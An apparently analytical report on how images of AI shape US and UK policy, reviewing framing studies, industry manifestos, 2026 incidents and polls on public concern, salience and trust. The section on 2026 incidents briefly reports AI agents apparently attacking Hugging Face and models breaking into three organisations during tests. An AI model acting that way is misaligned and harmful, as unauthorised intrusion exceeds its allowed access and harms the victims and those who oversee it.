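Researchers usually detect public images by coding texts: they label each passage by the problem, solution or theme it contains, then count the labels. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, did this for 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected on its AI website. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs for innovation, ethics and geopolitics frames, among other things. He called a frame dominant if it appeared in a document more often than either of the other two.

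| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents where it dominates | Share of all 63 documents where it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 | 63.5 per cent |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 | 19.0 per cent |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 | 6.3 per cent |

The other seven documents had no single dominant frame. Almost as many documents mentioned ethics as innovation, but Schiff found that officials often discussed ethics in the introduction and dropped it when they came to specific measures. They also treated ethics as a means to innovation. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that people who suspected a system of bias would be slower to accept it.

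The most common "problem" in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes rarely appeared. Only about 4 per cent of the 274 mentions of notable events concerned protests, scandals or disasters. Warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also rare, so the image of AI as catastrophic had little place in official American thinking before 2021.

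The documents gave experts a much larger role than the public. Fifty-seven mentioned experts and 46 mentioned the public, but only 24 proposed any concrete public engagement, and only 13 mentioned public opinion as something of interest. Plans to consult experts often specified participants and deadlines, whereas plans for the public mostly involved educating people about AI or winning their trust.

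Schiff suggests two reasons why some ethical concerns got further than others, both from Kingdon's multiple streams theory. Officials could turn privacy into an engineering standard, but they had no comparable technique for reducing inequality. Most American policymakers also would not accept large social reforms. An image of AI therefore seems to get further when it comes with a solution that an existing agency can carry out.

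One person did all the coding. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so the study provides little evidence about Congress or lobbying. Still, a department may not promote the image of AI one would expect, since some of the clearest ethical commitments came from the military and the intelligence agencies.

### Three manifestos

Government documents show which images officials accepted. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines what the promoters wanted. It compares three manifestos on the future they imagine, the social order they favour, the role they give to science, and how far they present the outcome as something people can still change.

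In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predicts that AI smarter than humans would disempower or kill everyone unless governments intervene, and calls for an international "off switch" for its development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem and that regulators and sceptics are holding it back. In its research philosophy, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) calls for affected communities to help design technology and be free to refuse it, and for researchers to pay the people who take part in their studies.

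The three would therefore give the decision to very different people. Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as favouring central, expert-led control, Andreessen as favouring entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR as favouring marginalised communities. On that reading, ordinary people have a regular part in decisions about AI only in DAIR's image.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. That reasonably describes Andreessen's confidence in markets, but it is unfair to MIRI and DAIR. They warn of what will happen unless people act, which is no more fatalistic than a doctor saying that an infection will spread without antibiotics. The charge fits governments better. Earlier research cited in the study found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented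 AI as inevitable. American senators took up the same idea in the hearings that Leach studied.

The comparison uses only one text for each camp, so it describes the ends of the debate better than the middle. Many people who fear a catastrophe want testing and audits rather than a halt. The study finds traces of the images in government policy, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose computing threshold treats a model's scale as a sign of danger. It does not explain how the ideas reached the officials who wrote the policy.

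### What AI executives write

If frontier developers controlled the subsystem together, one might expect their leaders to promote the same image. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) tested how far they agree about technology by looking for techno-supremacy, his term for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 executives and investors with major influence over AI and selected the seven who had written most substantially about its effects on society. He analysed two texts by each, 14 in total, dating from 2017 to 2025.

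He labelled the texts sentence by sentence. Each text's score is the weighted number of sentences per 1,000 words that support techno-supremacy minus the weighted number that oppose it. Suppose a 1,000-word essay has five sentences that admit a risk and five that propose to fix it with better technology. Each admission counts one point against techno-supremacy and each technical fix counts two points for it, so the essay scores 10 − 5 = 5. If the five proposals were for new laws instead, each would count two points against it, and the essay would score 0 − (5 + 10) = −15.

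The scoring is designed to catch the common tactic of acknowledging a risk mainly to introduce more technology. It also assumes a judgement about which remedies are better. If the risk is that thieves will copy a model, better security software may be more useful than a law, but recommending the software would raise the score.

Most of the executives shared a hopeful picture of where AI could lead, but they disagreed a great deal, including about its dangers. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Andreessen's two essays were among the most one-sided in favour of technology, while 2023 remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on his company's safety policy were the furthest in the other direction. Amodei's 2024 essay on AI's benefits was much more optimistic, though he still rejected the idea that progress was automatic.

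Pérez-Urbina also reports that the texts became more polarised, and on the whole more favourable to techno-supremacy, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The sample is too small to say much about why. Only four of the texts predate ChatGPT, and only Vinod Khosla and Sundar Pichai wrote both before and after it. Andreessen's essays are both from 2023, so his arrival in the sample may account for part of the polarisation even if nobody changed their mind. Pichai did change his emphasis, from explaining in 2020 why Google thought AI needed regulation to writing in 2025 about a golden age of innovation.

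### From catastrophe to competition, 2023 to 2025

British governments first presented AI as part of an industrial strategy for growth, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. Boris Johnson's government planned to rely on existing regulators, but Rishi Sunak's accepted that AI needed something more specific. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change to a perceived crisis. New chatbots had set off widespread warnings about a threat to human existence, and the government responded to that image of danger. Her explanation is plausible, but alarm may not have been the only cause, since the models really had improved quickly and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on the subject.

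Other governments were moving in the same direction. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the first international initiatives on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Bletchley summit. A commentary from the European University Institute describes how the officials behind such initiatives presented "frontier AI" as a turning point in human history. During the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI was already harming people and that those harms also felt existential to many of them. Her speech was a direct attempt to make present harms part of AI's public image alongside catastrophic risks.

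The emphasis on catastrophe didn't last. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, notes that Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047. Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, writing that they worried about the state's "innovation economy". They used the image of AI as a source of growth to oppose a bill based on its image as a catastrophic risk. The governor vetoed the bill.

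The race with China became more prominent before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that presented the government as a supporter of frontier companies against Chinese competition. This new image also led the administration to change the purpose of the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power. Officials had introduced it as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in the industry, but a 2024 memorandum turned it into a project for national competitiveness.

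Trump made the AI race the main theme of federal policy in January 2025, when he replaced Biden's executive order with one about removing barriers to American leadership. The idea spread to Europe, where the Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for AI and President Macron used a summit in Paris to advertise French nuclear power for data centres. Geopolitics had been the dominant frame in only four of the 63 documents that Schiff studied.

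Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this policy, that giving up safety oversight will make a country secure through AI dominance. He accepts that AI creates security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules. One difficulty is that every country can use the same reasoning. If the United States drops a safeguard to stay ahead of China, China has a reason to drop one too, and both may end up in the same relative position with more dangerous systems. A supporter of the race image could answer that China might not match American restraint. That would be a reason to keep the rules that take developers little time, and to look for ways to verify that both countries follow the others.

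### The incidents of 2026

Security incidents in 2026 revived the public image of AI as dangerous. OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents were sudden and easy to report, which made them focusing events. They also involved existing models and identifiable victims, whereas the warnings in 2023 had mostly concerned systems that nobody had built.

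People can interpret the same incident differently, however. After an attack, a supporter of the race image can conclude that America needs the best AI to defend its networks, while a company can describe the attack as a configuration error that engineers have since corrected. How much an incident changes the public image of AI therefore depends partly on who explains it first and whether others believe them.

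People inside the companies also began to argue publicly about how fast AI should advance. Employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

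When nuclear scientists voiced doubts about reactor safety, local activists and environmentalists joined them. Amodei's first two steps, by contrast, cover how companies would work with each other and with evaluators they had admitted. Coordination among competitors could slow a dangerous race, but it could also let the leading developers agree on how to manage the market, so outsiders would want to know the terms.

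Seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, six companies signed the White House accord, and in October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of frontier AI policy. The incidents were probably not the only reason for either step. But the first large federal responses to that summer's alarm were an agreement with the leading companies and a task force under an intelligence official, so the greater attention did not immediately widen participation in policymaking.

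### Does alarm bring outsiders in?

One view is that alarm opens a policy subsystem to outsiders. Most voters and legislators ignore technical arguments about model testing, but they may pay attention if they think the technology could kill them. Developers can then no longer treat the issue as a private matter between their engineers and a few officials. California's record supports this view. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 over the objections of large companies, and the state enacted a different frontier safety law the following year.

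The AI Now Institute argues that the catastrophic image had the opposite effect in 2023. In its account, speculation about future disasters distracted from existing harms and from laws that governments could already enforce. It also brought officials closer to the industry, because they had to ask developers whether frontier models were dangerous. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary. The American and British safety institutes worked on their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, so governments regulated at the industry's pace and relied on its expertise.

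AI Now's own account of SB 1047 gives safety advocates a good reply. The bill covered a narrow class of advanced models and the worst harms they might cause, and much of the industry fought it as hard as it could. Companies would have had little reason to do that if they expected the image of AI as catastrophic to protect them. AI Now can answer that developers welcome alarm while it leads to voluntary tests and object once it leads to legal duties. If so, the image of danger can support either remedy, and which remedy is proposed matters more than the image.

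*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains how the voluntary remedy can gain the advantage. It builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that file-sharing software was partly a way to reduce the burden of copyright law on its users. Yew and Judge add that a technology can also influence laws that do not exist yet, much as lobbying does. They apply this to several safety practices, including evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

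Companies describe evaluations as rigorous, which makes their voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability look sufficient. They also describe the science of evaluation as young. In 2023 OpenAI urged the government to help it mature, and in 2024 Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This justifies more research before Congress or a state passes a law. Companies then fund some of that research, which makes the tests more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating agencies, which had a reason to rate bonds generously because the banks that sold the bonds paid them.

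They make a similar point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, one AI system checks another's answers against written principles. A European Parliament document said the resulting system was designed in "compliance" with this method. A reader could easily take that to mean compliance with a law and conclude that humans have less need to check the system.

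Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people, and the strength of their case depends on what would have happened otherwise. A test can be reliable enough to justify caution but too unreliable to decide whether a company should pay a large fine, so someone who says both isn't necessarily being evasive. Anthropic also eventually gave SB 1047 hesitant support, saying that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed laws requiring evaluations, a practice that began as a substitute for law.

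The critics and the safety advocates overlap. Yew and Judge both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley safety research centre founded by Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They also cite work by Stephen Casper and two other AI researchers, who warn that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, as tobacco companies' demands once did. The practical disagreement is often about whether a government should wait for better tests before it acts, and someone who fears catastrophe can also oppose waiting.

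Secrecy is a more serious problem for the view that alarm opens the subsystem. The UK institute often does not publish its test results or say whether companies acted on them, according to reporting by Billy Perrigo that Yew and Judge quote. It cites security and intellectual property. The security reason may be sound, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would be dangerous. But citizens who can't see the results can't check whether the institute or the developer has been too lenient.

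Emergency planning raises the same issue. Chatham House (2026) recommends that governments give safety institutes formal powers to respond to an AI crisis, decide in advance what would trigger them, and prepare explanations of the crisis that would win public support. Planning ahead makes sense because officials could hardly consult the public while a dangerous system was spreading. But whoever writes the triggers and explanations would have great influence, and they are likely to be specialists. Chatham House wants the crisis powers to be democratically accountable, which a legislature could ensure by debating the triggers before a crisis.

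The history of nuclear power suggests that the kind of danger people fear affects how open policymaking is to outsiders. Fear of nuclear weapons justified the secrecy that helped keep outsiders out, while fear of reactor accidents gave people who lived near the plants a reason to demand a hearing.

Outsiders can document some dangers of frontier AI more easily than others. Organisations that AI agents break into have their own evidence and can publish it, as Hugging Face did in July, before OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely attackers. Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is likely to stay with the developer and a few officials with security clearance. Outsiders should therefore find it easier to gain influence from alarm about cyberattacks than from alarm about biological weapons, even if the weapons are the greater threat.

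## What the public thinks about AI risk

American polls from 2026 leave little doubt that most people are uneasy about AI. It is much less certain whether they care enough to force policymakers to include them, partly because the same poll answer can mean different things.

Salience is how much an issue weighs with someone compared with other issues. It is different from how likely or severe a respondent thinks a harm is, and from whether they want the government to adopt a particular policy. For example, a person may think an asteroid strike is almost impossible but would be catastrophic, and want the government to pay for a telescope that looks for asteroids, yet never consider the subject when voting. The same person may vote against the mayor over potholes that they are sure will get worse but consider a minor nuisance.

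### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study why lay people and experts rank dangers so differently. In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Both lay groups also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so they were judging something other than the death toll.

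Slovic explained the difference by how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it is. People dread a hazard when they cannot control it, did not choose it, and think it could kill many people at once. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show its effects. Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of Risk" reports that dread predicted lay opinion better than unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. He also argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills dozens, because people take the small accident as a sign that the operators do not understand the system.

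Frontier AI has almost every characteristic on both lists. Slovic's account therefore predicts that people will rate AI's risks highly, want strict rules, and react to incidents such as the break-ins of 2026 far more strongly than the damage alone would justify. It also suggests that concern about AI should fall as people get used to it.

The evidence on whether familiarity with AI reduces concern about it is mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American citizens in June and July. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to affect the country badly over the next decade, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of frequent users. This is consistent with familiarity reducing concern, but people who already like AI are also more likely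 to use it.

Americans' use of AI chatbots and their concern about AI have both risen. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Young adults are especially likely to use AI, yet 48 per cent of those under 30 expected it to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

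These trends don't refute Slovic, because the effect of familiarity may simply be small. Suppose that using AI caused the whole difference in the Annenberg survey, and that 54 per cent of non-users and about 35 per cent of users are pessimistic. The growth in chatbot use would then have lowered pessimism by only three points:

0.67 × 54 + 0.33 × 35 ≈ 48 per cent in 2024

0.51 × 54 + 0.49 × 35 ≈ 45 per cent in 2026

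News about lost jobs could easily outweigh any reassurance people get from using AI. Someone can also use a chatbot every day and still feel unable to influence what AI companies do. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, as saying of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Using AI more would do little to change that feeling, which is part of what Slovic calls dread.

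### Voters and AI researchers in 2023

Most polls ask how worried people are about AI without separating a risk's likelihood from its severity. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about each separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. The survey described 18 risks, from biased hiring to human extinction. For each one, respondents used one slider to rate its likelihood within a decade or two and another to rate its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

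Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than the researchers did, with a larger gap for severity. But the two groups agreed on much of the ranking. Both thought extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an AI-run dystopia were much less likely but much more severe than economic or ethical harms. A journalist could therefore use the same answers to report either that the public fears extinction or that it thinks extinction is unlikely.

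Respondents also said who should manage most of the risks. More than half of each group chose international treaties and organisations, a category that included non-governmental organisations. About 26 per cent of voters chose the companies that develop AI, compared with 15 per cent of researchers. Fewer than a quarter of voters chose national governments, so their greater support for companies may reflect doubts about government more than trust in companies.

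The researchers' answers need particular caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers, offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and 118 finished the survey, a response rate of about 1.5 per cent. When so few people reply, a small difference in response rates between groups can change the result substantially. If 30 per cent of the 8,000 were very worried about AI, and 3 per cent of them replied but only 1 per cent of the others did, the survey would receive 72 replies from worried researchers and 56 from the rest. Worried researchers would then make up 56 per cent of the respondents, although they were only 30 per cent of those invited.

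The invitations made this kind of bias more likely. The email to researchers had the subject line "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", so their interest in AI risk could affect whether they replied. The advertisement to voters mentioned only "societal issues". If worried researchers replied more often, the true gap between researchers and voters is larger than the survey suggests. But researchers who were tired of hearing about AI risk may have replied to say so, which would make the true gap smaller than the survey suggests. Some of the gap may also be due to demographics rather than expertise, since 99 of the 118 researchers were men, their average age was 32, and they came from around the world.

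The voter figures are imprecise too. The sample needed heavy weighting to resemble the electorate, which reduced its effective size to roughly 141 people. The 26 per cent figure therefore has a margin of error of about seven points. The ranking of risks, on which the two groups mostly agreed, is a better baseline for later surveys than any single percentage.

### How wording changes the answer

By 2026, polls consistently found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of 1,005 registered voters held this view in January. Pew found 63 per cent among 5,119 adults in February. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found 64 per cent among 2,140 adults polled from 24 to 28 September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

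Differences in the polls' wording had little effect. Fox asked about the use of AI, whereas AP-NORC asked about its development. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. Only 19 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "about the right pace", compared with 27 per cent of AP-NORC's, so uncertain people may choose the middle answer when they have to pick one.

Whether people say AI does more harm or good depends a lot on which answers a poll offers. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, almost everyone said AI was either good or bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Gallup (2026) let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that answer. The table also includes the Quinnipiac University poll reported in Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says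 AI is likely to harm*, and the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites.

| Pollster | Time and sample | What it asked | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | November 2026, voters | Will AI harm society more than help it? | about two-thirds | – |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026, more than 2,500 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57 per cent | 42 per cent |
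| Quinnipiac | March 2026, 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 55 per cent | – |
| Pew | February 2026, 5,119 adults | How will AI affect society over 20 years? ("equally" and "not sure" allowed) | 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Bentley University and Gallup | 2026, adults | Does AI do more harm or good? ("equal" allowed) | at most 39 per cent | 9 per cent |

Some of the majority against AI are therefore people who see both sides but lean negative when a poll offers no middle answer. Even so, supporters of AI are a minority in every version of the question, and their share is smallest when a middle answer is available.

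Questions about extinction have a different problem. In the October poll, 33 per cent said AI's growth carried a "high risk" of human extinction, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 73 per cent for AI hacking into secure computer systems. "High risk" combines likelihood and severity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might reasonably call that high because of what is at stake, but would not call a 2 per cent chance of losing a job high. The result shows that a third of Americans take the possibility of extinction seriously, but not that they expect it to happen.

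### What people would give up for safety

Support for regulation is broad. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68 per cent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people can approve of more rules in a survey without giving anything up, so pollsters sometimes ask them to choose between safety and something else. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 80 per cent of 1,002 registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, while 19 per cent chose innovation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly.

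Slower development is hardly a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, so these questions are less demanding than they look. A harder test would be to ask people about a loss they would notice, such as smaller pension savings or a longer wait for a cancer drug.

Support also falls as the proposed measure gets stronger. A CNBC survey found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent wanted it to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. That is still a majority for an idea that senators dismissed as unrealistic in 2023. But the question combined a pause with legislation, and some respondents may have wanted only the legislation.

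Competition with China makes the answers harder to interpret. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely, although people did want it to slow down. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim as important, so they did not have to choose between the two.

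A person can want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead without contradiction, as long as China slows down too. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the United States should slow down even if China does not. Many people may not have a settled answer, since a third of Americans were not sure which country was more advanced in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

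### Where the parties differ

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies greatly with the question.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation should protect the public before it promotes innovation (Fox News) | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| There is a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | 68 | 55 | 13 |
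| There is a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| There is a high risk of greater economic inequality (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | 66 | 36 | 30 |

*Figures are percentages of each party's supporters.*

The parties differ most on inequality, which divided them long before AI did, and hardly at all on the general aim of protecting the public. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split also resembles an older dispute. The parties may therefore agree less when legislators turn a shared worry into a particular bill.

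### Concern and salience

Polls can measure an issue's salience in several ways, which give very different impressions. One is to ask about each issue in turn, as Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) did with 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 74 per cent for petrol and energy prices, 73 per cent for food and consumer goods, and 48 per cent for people being unable to find work. Because respondents can say they are very concerned about every issue, this method tends to make all of them look important.

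People have to be more selective under other survey methods. The AP Voter Poll surveyed roughly 100,000 people who voted in the November midterms. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). When exit pollsters asked voters to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

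People outside the United States also gave AI low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People abroad may also be less concerned about AI. In 2025, Pew asked people in 24 other countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, and concern was lower in many of them than in the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

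AI's low ranking in polls may understate how much it matters politically. A worker who fears that software will replace her might choose "jobs" or "the economy" from a pollster's list. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as part of a wider system that is making their lives less secure. If so, the issue can gain influence without ranking near the top, although politicians might then respond by helping workers and ignore the testing of frontier models.

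### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners who want to make AI a more prominent issue disagree about which risks to emphasise. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second-last in most demographic groups.

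Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The claim about death is the weakest because it relies on terror management theory, and a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic results.

The method also only ranks messages against each other, so a person who finds all 18 dull still has to choose a "most compelling" one fifteen times. Three messages are too few to represent a theme reliably, and one unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. Respondents also did not have to act on the messages they chose. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

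Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. One works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in finding that better messages would mobilise people. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

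A British experiment supports their result on extinction but not on jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. The low score for extinction is more convincing than the ranking of the nearer harms, because two different methods produced it, while the ranking may depend on the country or the wording.

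These results are consistent with Slovic's account, which explains how risky people think something is, while the experiments measured what people would do about it. Someone may rate extinction as the worst possible outcome and still not know what signing a petition would achieve. With a local harm, there is usually an official people can blame and a decision that can be reversed.

The evidence also gives little support to the AI Now Institute's argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, at least as a claim about the public. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The same may not be true of officials, who have limited time and staff.

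### Trust in companies and government

A policy monopoly depends on outsiders accepting that the insiders are the right people to decide, and many Americans do not accept this about either AI companies or the government. This distrust threatens the monopoly more directly than fear of AI, which is not a threat by itself because frightened people may want to leave the problem to experts.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government and 59 per cent had little or none in companies. Since these figures add up to 126 per cent, at least 26 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in both. In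 the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42 per cent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought that they did.

Distrust of the government depends partly on who is in office. Democrats used to be more confident than Republicans in its ability to regulate AI, but by February 2026 they were less confident. In the Fox poll in January, 63 per cent of voters lacked that confidence, about the same as in 2023, but 57 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had it. The overall figure can therefore stay stable while opinion within each party changes a lot, and a Democratic president might reverse those changes without altering any AI policy. Voters don't have much faith in the opposition either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent said the Democrats, 21 per cent said the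 Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

Polls suggest that people want the companies to have a role in regulating AI. In the Fox poll from May, 54 per cent said that the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51 per cent who said so about the federal government. CBS found that people wanted companies and the government to share the job. However, "responsibility" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have meant that companies should help to write the rules, and others that companies should pay for any damage.

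The American questions also don't distinguish between incompetence and closeness to industry. People who think officials are honest but lack expertise might want CAISI to hire more engineers, perhaps from the companies, while those who think officials are too friendly with the companies would oppose such hires. Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, addresses insularity more directly. It found that 84 per cent of people in Britain worried that the government would put its relationship with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, and 89 per cent wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

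## How public concern reaches legislators and elections

Before public concern about AI changes a law, enough people have to pay attention for legislators to notice, and some of those people have to write, call or attend a meeting. Candidates then decide their positions, voters choose between the candidates, and the winners have to pass a bill.

Public concern can fail to influence policy at every stage. Legislators may hear mainly from the people who post most often. A worker who fears for her job may think retraining is her own responsibility and never contact a legislator. If both candidates promise to make AI safe, voters who care about safety cannot choose between them on that issue. If the candidates differ, a voter may agree with one on AI and the other on taxes. A bill with majority support can still fall short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate, or be vetoed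 by the president.

Two studies test the early stages, though both deal with AI policy before it became a major election issue. The 2026 midterms are a rough test of the later stages.

### Does Congress pick up what the public discusses?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares what the public and Congress posted about AI on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to identify those that discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and a post could count under more than one topic.

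Interest in AI grew over the three years, and two growing series will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used ARIMA models, which can model weekly changes and allow for random variation that carries over between weeks. He estimated how many more posts Congress sent in a week when public posts rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one found if there were no real relationship.

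| Subject of the posts | Extra posts by Congress per week | Increase over the baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4 per cent | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2 per cent | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1 per cent | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7 per cent | 0.733 |

The relationship was much weaker in the other direction. When Congress posted more about AI, public posts rose by only about 2 per cent. Schiff's second model, in which the public, Congress and the newspaper could all affect each other after a delay, gave much the same pattern. Public posts accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

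Schiff concludes that the public influences how much attention Congress pays to AI in general and to innovation, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. The conclusion about ethics is less secure than the table suggests, because the data can't show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on innovation. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.19 for innovation and 0.18 for ethics. The two effects differ by 0.20, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.26 if the estimates are independent.

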